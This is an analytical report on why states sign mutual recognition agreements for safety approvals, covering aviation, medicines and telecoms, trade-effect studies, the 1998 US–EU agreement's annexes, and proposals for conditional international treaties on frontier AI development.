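# Market access as the motive for mutual recognition of safety approvals, and whether frontier AI offers a comparable one

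## What states accept when they recognise each other's safety approvals

Mutual recognition means that states accept some part of each other's safety checks on traded goods. Governments want proof that an aircraft or a medicine is safe before anyone sells it on their territory. Each government has its own rules and inspectors, so a product that crosses a border can go through much the same examination twice. Since the 1990s states have signed many agreements to reduce this repetition, and some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow the idea.

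Suppose a Brazilian company designs a regional jet. Brazil's aviation authority studies the drawings and the results of ground and flight tests, then issues a type certificate, which is an authority's approval of an aircraft design. An American airline cannot rely on that certificate alone, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design too. The FAA normally does this through a validation, which is the importing state's own review of a design that the exporting state has already certified. A validation is usually shorter than starting again from the drawings.

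Suppose a factory near Basel makes tablets for Swiss and Canadian patients. Swiss inspectors check that it follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making and controlling medicines. Without an agreement between the two countries, Health Canada, the regulator responsible for medicines in Canada, would want to inspect the factory itself, and the importer would have to test each batch again on arrival. Switzerland and Canada have an agreement that covers both, so Health Canada can rely on the Swiss inspection and the importer does not have to repeat the batch tests. It is one of eleven agreements on medicines that appear in the US National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020).

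A firm makes a product and first gets it approved in the exporting state, then seeks to sell it in the importing state. Market access is legal permission to sell there. Duplicate testing occurs when the importing state reassesses what the exporting state has already assessed. Conformity assessment is trade officials' term for the testing, inspection and certification that show whether a product meets a state's rules.

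SECO's *International Agreements (Mutual Recognition Agreements)*, a guide from the Swiss government's economic affairs office, distinguishes two burdens on exporters. If the two countries have different technical rules, an exporter may need to make two versions of its product. If the importing country does not accept tests from the exporting country, the exporter must pay to have the product assessed twice, even if it satisfies both sets of rules. Most recognition agreements remove only the repeated assessment.

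### From equal treatment to recognised rules

The weakest obligation a state can take on towards foreign goods is national treatment. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes it as a duty not to discriminate against foreign products, which leaves the importing state otherwise free to set whatever standards it likes. The Brazilian jet must then pass the same examination as an American one, even though it has already passed another at home.

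Under harmonisation, states adopt the same rules, so the same version of a product can be sold in both markets, though the importing state may still insist on testing it itself. SECO describes "extended" agreements for cases where the rules are already aligned, as they are in certain sectors between Switzerland and the European Union (EU). Under these agreements, one assessment in the exporting country gives access to both markets.

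Under mutual recognition of rules, the importing state accepts more. The two states keep different rules, but the importing state admits goods that meet the exporting state's rules, on the ground that both sets aim at an equivalent level of safety. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Under the second, goods that may lawfully be sold in Australia may also be sold in New Zealand, and vice versa. Shared institutions support both arrangements. The EU has a Commission to police its market and a court to enforce the rules, while Australia and New Zealand share a food safety agency and have had close economic ties for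 decades.

The far more common instrument is the mutual recognition agreement, or MRA, in which each state accepts specified tests, inspections or certificates issued in the other. Despite the name it does not involve recognition of the other state's rules. In the ordinary case it works like this:

1. The importing state satisfies itself that a particular laboratory or certification body in the exporting state is competent, and knows the importing state's requirements.
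2. The manufacturer makes the product to the importing state's rules.
3. The laboratory at home tests it against those rules and issues a certificate.
4. The importing state accepts the certificate, and the goods enter without a further test.

The same holds in the other direction. Recognition is reciprocal, and each side grants it because it receives recognition of similar value. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements, most often for telecoms equipment, electronic goods and good manufacturing practice. They stress that the importing state "neither gives up nor adapts" any of its safety, health or environmental objectives. Drug agreements differ slightly, in that the partners first establish that their inspectorates are equivalent, and inspectors then check factories against manufacturing standards that both sides have agreed.

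A regulator can also practise reliance, which means using a foreign regulator's work while still making its own decision. Reliance need not be mutual. Mexico, for example, eased its drug shortages by recognising medicine approvals from authorities it trusted, according to the National Academies.

A state that "recognises" a foreign safety approval may be accepting a test result, a rule or the approval itself. If it accepts a test result, it relies on someone else's finding of fact, such as whether a factory keeps proper records. If it accepts a foreign rule, it adopts another government's view of how much safety is enough. Accepting an approval goes further still, because the state also accepts someone else's decision that the evidence satisfies the rule and permission should be given. Ordinary mutual recognition agreements concern facts and the competence of those who establish them. People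 can easily forget this when they cite aircraft and medicines as precedents for states deferring to one another on safety.

### What the importing state keeps

Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe mutual recognition as a transfer of regulatory authority from the state where a product is sold to the state where it originates. They add that the transfer is always conditional, and the drug agreements show how extensive the conditions can be. The regulators evaluate each other's systems at length before they sign. Afterwards, under specified conditions, each may still inspect any factory, including one that its partner has just inspected. Each also keeps its own enforcement powers. It can detain goods at the border, ask for a recall or demand more information, and its partner need not do the same. Under their agreement, Australia and Singapore each decide what level of protection they consider necessary,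 but they must notify each other of any enforcement action within 15 days.

The coverage is also narrow. A GMP inspection establishes that a factory makes its products properly and consistently, not that a medicine works or that its benefits outweigh its side effects. Virtually all the drug MRAs also waive batch testing in the importing country if each batch has a certificate that the manufacturer made and checked it as the law and the marketing authorisation require. Countries still decide for themselves whether to approve the medicine. The National Academies give a good reason for this: a regulator in Australia, with its strong sun and high rates of skin cancer, might reasonably decide differently about a skin medicine from a regulator in a cooler country. Regulators also have to explain themselves at home when something goes wrong, even if a foreign regulator did the inspection.

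In aviation, as with medicines, the importing state makes the final decision, since validation ends with its own authority approving the design. A state that distrusts a foreign certificate can spare its citizens most of the risk by keeping the aircraft off its register or the tablets out of its pharmacies.

### The market-access explanation

The usual explanation for why states sign mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) is market access. Correia de Brito and colleagues state that the purpose of an MRA is to ease entry to the parties' markets by eliminating duplicate testing. This explanation often combines two separate claims.

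The exporter claim is that firms selling abroad gain from MRAs, and that this gain moves governments to negotiate. An MRA spares these firms a second test, the wait for it, and the risk of rejection at the border over a slight difference in testing method. It would count against the claim if firms hardly used the agreements they have, if trade in the covered goods grew no faster than trade in similar goods without an agreement, or if agreements failed in the sectors where exporters wanted them most. The US–EU agreement of 1998, which is only partly in operation, is an obvious test of the last possibility. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that existing studies find a positive but often weak effect on trade, and that little is known about how often companies use MRAs or how much they save. They add that most of the cost of technical barriers comes from differences between the rules themselves,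 which a traditional MRA does not change. The gain may therefore be real but too small to explain much about why governments negotiate.

The regulator claim is that the authorities gain too, because an inspector who doesn't have to visit Basel can visit a riskier factory elsewhere. Evidence against it would be that regulators keep inspecting the same sites after an agreement takes effect, that agreements take more staff time than they free, or that regulators resisted agreements their trade ministries wanted. The sources differ. The National Academies expect savings that grow as trust between regulators reduces the need to verify. In the OECD study, administrations and regulators widely regard MRAs as resource-intensive, especially in specialist staff. Both can be right, because much of the resources go into negotiation and mutual evaluation early on, while any savings come later.

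A regulator can save work by reading a trusted foreign regulator's report without signing a reciprocal agreement, as Mexico's did. The saving therefore explains why it relies on foreign work, but not why it would sign such an agreement. The reason for signing must be either that exporters want something in return or that the regulator needs confidential reports available only under an agreement.

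The gains from an agreement may also differ from the motives for signing it. Signatories may not have foreseen the savings it brings, or may have hoped for savings that never arrive. Evidence about effects is easier to find than evidence about motives, but it only indirectly helps explain why states sign.

### A conditional agreement on AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. States could recognise each other's safety approvals for these models in two ways. A state might accept a friendly state's tests of a model that a company wants to sell in both countries. This is close to an ordinary mutual recognition agreement, because the company has a product to sell in a foreign market and a second test to avoid. Or a state might accept a rival state's decision to let one of its developers train a more powerful model. In that case, there may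 be no product yet and no company trying to sell anything abroad.

The second arrangement comes from proposals for a conditional treaty. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for signatories, which should include at least the United States and China, to agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would judge when that point has come.

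*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes oversight of models above a threshold of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The institutes or other public bodies would test these models during development, with access to their inner workings. They would have to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the dangers stay within set limits. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused.

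Within each country, such a system would look something like the licensing scheme in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a licence before training any model with more than 10^25 operations. It would also have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures, and could not develop a system without a safety case.

Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most searching tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, because these tests require deep access and security clearance. The institutes would therefore probably have to recognise each other's evaluation results. A full conditional agreement would also require states to accept the decisions based on those results. A developer in state A would submit its evidence to A's regulator, which would issue a development verdict, a finding that the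 developer has shown the project is safe enough to begin or continue. State B would then have to treat the project as lawful under the agreement without examining it again, and A would have to do the same for projects approved by B.

States could avoid that duty through joint testing, in which both states, or inspectors whom both accept, would assess the project together. They could also leave the decision to a central authority. Under *Article IV* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, an international agency could order a pause in a training run that showed worrying capabilities, and the run could resume only when the agency judged it safe.

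The duty to accept a development verdict is unusually heavy compared with the duties in trade agreements. States would have to accept an approval, which drug regulators have kept for themselves. The tests behind the verdict are also less settled than those behind a type certificate. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. The verdict also concerns production. Nicolaidis and Shaffer observe that importing states have traditionally left production to the exporting state and regulated only the product that reaches the consumer, so the United States took in Mexican goods without a treaty on Mexican labour law. GMP inspections are an exception, but importing states carry them out because the drugs will reach their own consumers. A dangerous training run could do harm abroad without any sale, and refusing to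 recognise the verdict would not keep the harm out. Rivals may also care about relative gains (whether a bargain leaves them ahead of or behind each other), and not only about what each of them saves.

No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on AI, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He cited aviation and medicine as technologies that had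 earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The US government opposes new international bodies to govern AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Earlier that month, Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported that American officials would press the other members of the G20 group of large economies not to create new oversight bodies.

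The United States and China have agreed on something much smaller. At a summit in September they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before their release. Such an exchange would not commit either government to accept the other's test results or its permission to train a model.

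## What exporters save when a second round of testing is dropped

A firm that needs a second approval before it can sell abroad may have to pay test fees, change its product, and delay sales without knowing when they can begin. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) removes only some of these burdens, so its value can vary widely between exporters.

### The exporter's calculation

Exporters pay for more than the laboratory's work. Cernat (2022), in *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, describes exporters who have to ship samples abroad and hire local intermediaries to handle certification. A Lithuanian exporter of metal products estimated that such procedures could cost up to 33% of the value of the goods. A Greek producer of frozen yoghurt could find no accredited halal certifier in Greece and paid €60,000 a year to use one abroad.

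An MRA lets the firm use a laboratory at home, but the laboratory may have to run extra tests if the two states' rules differ. The firm saves the whole fee only where one set of tests serves both states. *Technical Barriers to Trade* (Johnson 2008), a US International Trade Commission staff working paper, gives a clear example. China, Mexico and Brazil based their rules for telecoms equipment on the same international standards as many other countries, but required manufacturers to repeat the tests on their territory.

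Engineering changes can cost far more than tests, and an ordinary MRA does not remove the need for them. Johnson reports that carmakers selling worldwide built three versions of their vehicles, partly because American and European rules differed. A 1996 transatlantic industry conference concluded that designing separate versions could add up to 10% to the cost of a car.

Delay matters most for products that go out of date quickly. In the early 2000s a typical information technology product sold for only 12 to 18 months, so losing even one month noticeably reduced its revenue. According to industry officials whom Johnson cites, China could take 13 weeks to approve telecoms equipment in 2005, compared with 30 days in the United States and Japan.

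A firm that does not know how long approval will take also has trouble planning production and advertising. Rules may change while it waits, or officials may apply them without explanation. When Brazil required all imported toys to be tested in laboratories there, importers reported that the average time to bring in consumer products rose from 60 days to about 140. Some firms set up departments to follow foreign rules, and others give up on the market.

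A hypothetical firm expects foreign sales of $10 million a year at a 20% margin, for an annual profit of $2 million. The importing state requires a repeat test, which costs $200,000 and delays the launch by six months. The delay costs the firm up to $1 million in profit. An agreement that removed both the test and the delay would save the firm up to $1.2 million, most of it from launching earlier.

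The firm loses the full $1 million only if it never recovers those six months of sales, for example because a newer product will replace this one on a fixed date. If the product would sell for five years whenever it was launched, the firm earns the same profit six months later and loses mainly interest, roughly $300,000 at 8% a year. If the firm can get the foreign approval while waiting for the one at home, the delay may cost nothing.

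The repeat test also takes a larger share of a smaller exporter's profit. A firm with foreign sales of $500,000 a year earns only $100,000 at the same margin, so the test uses up two years' profit. Cernat notes that the average small or medium-sized exporter in the EU sold less than €1 million abroad in 2020, while the average for larger exporters was more than €25 million. An agreement may therefore do most for firms that do not yet export. It does nothing for a firm with no prospect of foreign sales, because that firm would not face a second test or lose selling time to one.

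### What trade data show

Economists often use a gravity model to look for an agreement's effect on trade. The model predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them. If, once an agreement is in force, the partners trade more than the model predicts, the agreement may be the reason.

Baller (2007), in *Trade effects of regional standards liberalization*, used a two-stage gravity model to separate the decision to export from the amount exported. MRAs had a strong positive effect on both. Overall, easing technical barriers did much more for the chance that a new firm would export than for the sales of firms already exporting. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that, in the two industries Baller covered, existing exporters of medical devices gained strongly from MRAs, while those of telecoms equipment gained little or nothing. The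 larger effect on newcomers makes sense if approval is mainly a fixed cost, since established exporters have already paid it for the products they sell.

In the simple model in *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004), a firm pays a fixed cost F once for each different standard it has to meet. If N markets accept the same standard and each brings in a profit of V before that cost, the firm enters when N × V is at least F. The small exporter above earns $100,000 a year in one market and faces a $200,000 test, so it could not recover the cost within a year unless a second such market accepted the same test.

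They then compared trade among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001, industry by industry, before and after agreements on standards. They allowed for conditions in each country's industry in each year, and for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance. The results depended heavily on rules of origin, which here limit an agreement's benefits to goods made in member countries. Without such rules, an MRA raised trade between members by about 89%, and their imports from non-members also rose. With these rules, trade between members rose more than tenfold, but their imports from non-members fell by 38%. The fall was 39% for developing countries and 28% for rich ones.

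These figures are too large to take at face value. Chen and Mattoo suggest that the tenfold rise may reflect how little the members traded in those industries beforehand. In the same regression, members of agreements without rules of origin also increase their exports to the rest of the world about fivefold, far more than their trade with each other. One partner dropping a test cannot easily explain so large a rise in sales to everyone else. The model also assumes that firms can choose the least strict standard in the region, which most real agreements don't allow. The direction of the effects is more credible than their size. *Regionalism in standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008), the later journal version, also found that MRAs generally promote trade unless they contain restrictive rules of origin.

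Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012), as summarised by Correia de Brito and colleagues, found that commitments on technical barriers in regional trade agreements raised trade by a smaller amount, about 7%. That figure covers all such commitments, not just mutual recognition. Harmonising the rules themselves raised trade more than mutual recognition did. For testing and certification alone, however, MRAs raised trade more than harmonising the procedures did, and the effects were stronger in heavily regulated industries.

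Other studies mostly agree that the effect is positive. Vancauteren's survey of the literature up to mid-2009, which Correia de Brito and colleagues also report, found nine studies of MRAs based on interviews, questionnaires or cases. Six reported a clear increase in trade, and three reported a small effect or none. Of three statistical studies, two found an increase. The third, which did not, examined the agreement between Australia and the EU only two or three years after it took effect.

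More recently, Cernat, a trade official at the European Commission, reported that MRAs raise the value of exports by 15–40%, and the probability that firms export new products or enter new markets by up to 50%. These figures come from Baller, from Chen and Mattoo, and from a 2021 study by Prayer, so they partly repeat the earlier evidence.

The Commission also surveyed exporters in 2022 and received just over 200 replies. About a third of respondents used at least one of the EU's agreements, and 80% of those users named lower costs as a reason. Cernat argues that a third is about what one would expect, because the partner countries take somewhat less than a third of EU exports. The comparison is rough, since many of those exports are products the agreements do not cover, and firms interested in the agreements were probably more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that the agreements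 are useful to some exporters.

### Why the estimated cost of duplicate testing is small

Correia de Brito and colleagues also look at the costs directly and expect a smaller gain. They cite estimates that regulatory barriers added 21.5% to the cost of American goods exported to the EU and 25.4% to the cost of European goods exported to the US. They judge that duplicate testing and certification account for no more than a few percentage points of this. For electrical and electronic goods, where the barriers added 6.5% in each direction, they estimate that the extra American certification European exporters need adds about 2% at most.

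Their strongest evidence comes from telecoms equipment, where barriers still cost 19.1% in one direction and 22.9% in the other, even though a transatlantic MRA for the industry was working well. They infer that differences between the rules matter much more than repeated tests. The figures show that large costs can remain under an MRA, but not how much the MRA saved, which would require an estimate of the costs before it took effect.

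The estimates also leave out lost selling time, which Correia de Brito and colleagues acknowledge is a major cost. In the invented example, the repeat test costs 2% of a year's foreign sales, well within the estimated few percentage points, while the delay costs as much as 10%. An estimate that counts only the test would miss most of what that firm could save.

Cernat cites a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who described over 2,300 problems with testing and certification. In more than 90% of these cases, the firms blamed procedural obstacles at least in part, rather than the technical requirements alone. But a count of complaints doesn't measure how much each problem costs. The complaints also concerned certification, not the whole expense of adapting products to foreign rules, so the survey can be consistent with the cost estimates.

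### Who wants an agreement and who resists

Firms in the importing state may welcome a second test that keeps foreign goods out. Baldwin (2000), in *Regulatory Protectionism, Developing Nations and a Two-Tier World Trade System*, describes how such barriers arise without anyone planning them. A government that wants to regulate lifts probably employs few experts on making them, so it asks the domestic manufacturers. They recommend rules and tests that suit their own lifts, perhaps sincerely believing these are best, and foreign manufacturers then have to adapt.

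Baldwin argues that a government may later remove a barrier its own industry likes because large and small firms come to want different things once another country offers to remove its barrier in return. A large, efficient manufacturer loses some protection at home but gains sales abroad, and it gains again when weaker competitors close or sell out. A small firm that sells only at home faces new competition without gaining any sales. Both would oppose opening the home market for nothing in return, so the large firms lobby for a reciprocal agreement rather than one-sided reliance on foreign tests. Baldwin expects this mostly in industries where countries sell similar products to each other, and says that the 1998 US–EU agreement resulted mainly from talks between companies.

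Some exporters oppose MRAs. Johnson reports that the main American trade association for electrical products opposed MRAs for electrical equipment in general. Much of that equipment faced only voluntary standards in the United States but compulsory ones in most other countries, so an MRA might have brought more regulation at home. The association supported MRAs for electrical medical equipment, which the US government already regulated strictly.

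Test laboratories have reasons both to support and to oppose an MRA. When an importing state accepts only its own laboratories' results, foreign manufacturers have to pay those laboratories. An MRA lets manufacturers use other laboratories, and Cernat expects the extra competition to lower fees. A laboratory that depends on foreign customers may therefore resist. One with many exporters nearby may welcome the chance to certify their goods for foreign markets, and more than 80 laboratories and certifiers outside the EU do this under the EU's agreements. However, the resistance is inferred from laboratories' interests, and Cernat's evidence concerns those that chose to take part.

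### How one agreement leads to demands for another

An agreement between two countries can hurt exporters in a third, even if the rules for those exporters stay the same. Suppose the firm in the example competes with a similar company in a country outside the agreement. The firm inside the agreement saves up to $1.2 million, while its competitor still pays for the test and waits six months. That gives the competitor a reason to ask its own government for an agreement.

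Baldwin saw this happen when the EU created its single market. Western European countries outside the EU found that their firms had second-class access, and their governments hurried to join either the EU or the European Economic Area, which extends much of the single market to non-members. But the single market covered much more than testing. Baldwin acknowledges that agreements limited to testing have only a limited effect on competitiveness, so they should put less pressure on outsiders.

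Rules of origin determine which exporters an MRA leaves out. Chen and Mattoo note that the EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand covered only goods made in the member countries, while those with the United States and Canada also covered goods made elsewhere and imported through a member country. Under the second kind, a manufacturer in a third country can benefit without its government signing anything. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that relatively few MRAs contain rules of origin, which suggests that the 38% fall in imports overstates the harm to many outsiders.

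An excluded country can get its own agreement only if the importing state trusts its laboratories and officials, and Baldwin expected few developing countries to earn that trust. The result would be a two-tier system, in which rich countries recognise each other's tests and poorer ones keep paying for a second round. The EU has signed its agreements mostly with developed countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Pressure from excluded exporters may have helped to spread these agreements, but the EU would have signed with much the same countries if it had approached those it trusted most.

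### When states prefer recognition to harmonisation

Formal models add the importing state's side of the decision. The OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) sets the savings from accepting foreign tests against the risk that a dangerous product gets through. The net benefit is

W = T − p × D

where T is the gain from lower trade costs, p is the increase in the probability of a wrong certificate, and D is the damage that a faulty product would do. If accepting foreign certificates saves $1.2 million and adds one percentage point to the risk of a serious mistake, the state gains as long as the damage would be less than $120 million.

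Greater trust in the foreign laboratories lowers p. Good market surveillance (checking products already on sale) lowers D because officials can withdraw a faulty product before it does much harm. Under the OECD model, testing in the importing state is preferable for products that could do very great damage, even at a high cost to trade.

Harmonisation would save exporters more, but it is much harder to negotiate. In the 1970s the EU's members tried to agree unanimously on common product rules, and Baldwin reports that they took 11 years to settle the rules for mineral water. Governments had to work out how each proposed rule would affect safety and their own firms, which was difficult with thousands of technical products. Recognising each other's tests avoids this work. Recognising each other's rules is harder, and Chen and Mattoo point out that the EU had to harmonise first where the rules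 differed widely.

*Mutual Recognition for Sale* (Cai and Jørgensen, 2017) examines which outcome two governments would reach by bargaining. In its model, one firm in each country sells to the home market. The home government can accept the foreign firm's existing standard, require its own, or choose something in between. The standards are equally good for consumers, but the foreign firm's cost per unit rises as it moves towards the home standard, reaching e when it complies fully. The home firm's production cost is c per unit higher than the foreign firm's, and the tariff is t per unit.

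Without a bargain, the home government accepts the foreign standard if e is less than 2(c + t). Consumers then gain from cheaper imports and the government collects more tariff revenue, which together outweigh the home firm's loss of profit. If e is higher, the government insists on the home standard to protect its own firm. The foreign government can then offer to pay the home government to accept the foreign standard. The foreign firm would gain more from recognition than the home country would lose, so there is always a payment that leaves both countries better off, and the bargain ends in full recognition. In a real agreement, access to the foreign market could replace the payment.

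The result assumes that both standards are equally safe. That is reasonable for electric plugs of different shapes, but a safety regulator has to decide whether the standards are equally safe. The OECD model does not assume equal safety, and in that model a large saving for exporters may not be enough.

### From benefit to motive

None of these studies shows that exporters' savings caused governments to sign. Chen and Mattoo acknowledge that governments may have chosen industries in which trade was already growing, in which case the growth led to the agreement. To establish a motive, one would need to know who asked for an agreement, what they wanted, and whether governments refused similar requests in other industries.

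MRAs are especially common for telecoms and electronic equipment, which gives some support to the exporter claim. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute this partly to supply chains that cross many borders, where delays and uncertainty are costly. Firms in these industries therefore have much to gain from faster approval. However, telecoms equipment also has to work with equipment from other countries, which gives governments another reason to cooperate.

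In other industries, large potential savings have not been enough to produce broad mutual recognition. Correia de Brito and colleagues observe that mutual recognition agreements are scarce in heavily regulated industries such as chemicals and cars, although technical barriers there tend to be high. In medicines, agreements cover factory inspections but not approval of the drug. Exporters would presumably like to avoid a second approval in all these cases. This fits the OECD model, in which the importing state refuses foreign assessments when a mistake would do too much damage. Exporters' savings may explain why governments start negotiating, but how much they can agree on depends on regulators' confidence in foreign assessments.

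Exporters can also save money without an MRA. Johnson reports that companies increasingly preferred a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the firm itself certifies that its product meets the rules and takes responsibility if it does not. This can spare the firm an outside test. Governments can also recognise foreign tests unilaterally, as Hong Kong did for tests of telecoms equipment by laboratories accredited elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. Exporters who want fewer tests are therefore not necessarily asking for an MRA.

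It is also unclear whether exporters kept pressing for MRAs after the first agreements. Cernat calls MRAs a neglected tool and notes that the EU's agreements are more than 20 years old and cover little of newer requirements such as cybersecurity certification. Many firms in the 2022 survey did not know whether they used an MRA. Exporters in general therefore seem unlikely to have been the main force behind the agreements, although a few large companies could have lobbied effectively while most exporters ignored the agreements.

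## Why some parts of the 1998 US–EU agreement worked and others did not

A few large companies lobbied hard for the mutual recognition agreement that the United States and the EU concluded in 1998. It consisted of a common framework and six annexes, each for a different group of products. Three of the annexes never came into operation, although the same two governments signed all six and the same business lobby supported them. Because so much else was equal, the annexes are a better test of the market-access explanation than agreements between different pairs of countries.

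### How exporters and trade officials got an agreement

American companies became worried in the late 1980s, when the EU set out to remove the remaining regulatory barriers between its members by 1992. Egan (2000) explains in *Mutual Recognition and Standard-Setting* that testing was a particular concern because, where EU law required outside certification, it accepted certificates only from "notified bodies", European certifiers approved by a member state. American laboratories could do some of the work as subcontractors, but the arrangement was cumbersome and the product might still face further checks. Businesses estimated that about half of the $110 billion of American exports to the EU needed some form of EU certification. The US government first asked for a seat in European standard-setting, and turned to mutual recognition after the Europeans refused.

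The EU negotiated partly to show that the single market would not become a "Fortress Europe", and in September 1992 its governments authorised the Commission to seek MRAs with several trading partners. In 1995 chief executives of large American and European firms formed the Transatlantic Business Dialogue (TABD), which pressed both governments for a system in which one test would be accepted everywhere. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion, and the companies also stressed how much earlier they could launch their products.

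The dialogue came too late to have started the four-year talks, but it kept up the pressure to finish them. Even so, Commission officials told Egan that they considered its recommendations without feeling bound by them. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that some American firms also hoped an agreement with Europe would force US regulators to simplify domestic certification.

For the EU, Commission officials who were used to balancing trade against safety handled all the annexes. In the US, trade officials negotiated the framework, but each regulator negotiated the annex for its own products. Two of these regulators, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, were reluctant to rely on foreign certificates. Egan reports that the two sides abandoned an earlier pilot programme of regulatory cooperation, proposed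 in 1994, after American agencies complained that they would lose autonomy.

Negotiators began with eleven proposed sectors and ended with six. The Americans wanted a separate deal for each sector, while the Europeans wanted a package in which gains in one sector would offset concessions in another. According to Steffenson's *The Institutionalisation of EU-US Relations* (2001), the Commission thought that agreements on telecoms and pleasure boats would favour American exporters, so it would not accept them without one on medicines, which would favour European exporters.

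In the autumn of 1996 the whole package stalled over medicines, because the two sides could not agree on a definition of good manufacturing practice. Congress was then considering reforming the FDA, which critics thought slow and overcautious. Business persuaded Congress to include a clause supporting MRAs in the resulting 1997 law. Egan attributes the FDA's retreat to this pressure, not to a change of mind among its staff. The agency was also short of money and could hope to leave some foreign inspections to Europeans. An FDA official later told Steffenson that the decision had been political and had left the technical agencies no choice.

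The agreement's history is better evidence of motive than trade statistics. Exporters asked for the agreement, and trade officials wanted it both to help them and to support transatlantic relations. The FDA accepted it largely under pressure from Congress.

### What happened to the six annexes

Each annex set a transition period for regulators to learn to trust each other's certifiers or inspectors. The periods were longest for medicines and medical devices, and Correia de Brito and colleagues see signs that negotiators used the extra time to win over unwilling regulators.

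| Annex | US regulator | Transition period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | FCC | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | Coast Guard | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | OSHA | 24 months | Never in operation |
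| Medical devices | FDA | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Defunct in 2003 |
| Drug manufacture | FDA | 3 years | Never in operation on the 1998 terms |

Correia de Brito and colleagues call half of the agreement a success, referring to 2003, when three of the six annexes were working. The annex on recreational craft lapsed in 2006, so they report only two as operational in 2016. The working annexes covered about a fifth of the trade that the agreement was meant to help. That share is based on 1995 trade in the five sectors other than recreational craft, so the lapse of that annex does not change it.

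**Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility.** Rules on electromagnetic compatibility limit the interference that one electrical device causes in others. Manufacturers on both sides could gain from these two annexes, and in telecoms they increasingly worked to the same international standards. The FCC had to give up some control. Until 1998 only the FCC could certify new telecoms equipment, but that year it began to let private laboratories do so, which American manufacturers also wanted for their sales at home. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 bodies to certify telecoms equipment for Europe and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility.

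The annexes on telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility soon mattered less to American exporters. The EU began to accept a supplier's own declaration of conformity for telecoms equipment in 1998, and dropped compulsory outside certification for electromagnetic compatibility in 2004. American manufacturers could then sell these products in Europe without a certificate from any laboratory. The annexes could still help European firms selling to the United States, but the EU's unilateral rule changes had given American firms more than the agreement did.

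**Recreational craft.** Only American boatbuilders stood to gain from this annex. The EU required outside certification, while the US Coast Guard already let builders certify their own boats and so had nothing to give up. The annex was easy to implement, but builders hardly used it. They had long-standing arrangements with European certifiers who knew their boats, and saw little reason to switch. Only one American certifier, UL, applied to take part, and by 2012 the list of designated American bodies was empty. The annex stopped working in 2006, after the EU added noise and emissions limits to rules that had previously dealt with safety.

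European manufacturers had more to gain than American ones from the medical device annex, because the EU let makers of lower-risk devices declare conformity themselves while the FDA reviewed such devices before sale. The annex excluded high-risk devices and listed hundreds of other types. For the annex to work, the FDA would have had to rely on reports from private certifiers in Europe. Steffenson reports that the FDA first said it could not hand over the final decision to outsiders, and dropped its opposition only when a 1997 law widened its power to delegate. The two sides then failed to complete the joint exercises meant to build confidence, even after a two-year extension.

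The annex on drug manufacturing required the most of the FDA. Once the FDA had found a European inspectorate equivalent to its own, it would have to accept inspections carried out under European manufacturing rules, whereas under the other five annexes European certifiers would test products against American rules. The FDA decided that it had to examine EU law as well as the laws and inspection practices of each of the 15 member states, and it asked their inspectors to join it in training and inspections. It complained that it had received too little money for this work. One FDA official said the agency had refused to "compromise its mission of protecting health for balance of trade purposes". The three years allowed for the review ended before it was complete, and regulators revived the annex only much later, in a revised form.

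### Why nobody in America pressed OSHA

The electrical safety annex offered American manufacturers almost nothing. In the EU, a manufacturer could declare that its low-voltage equipment was safe and start selling it. In the United States, OSHA required electrical products used at work to be tested by a laboratory it recognised. An American maker of workshop tools could therefore already sell in Europe without an outside test, while its European competitor had to pay for one before selling in America.

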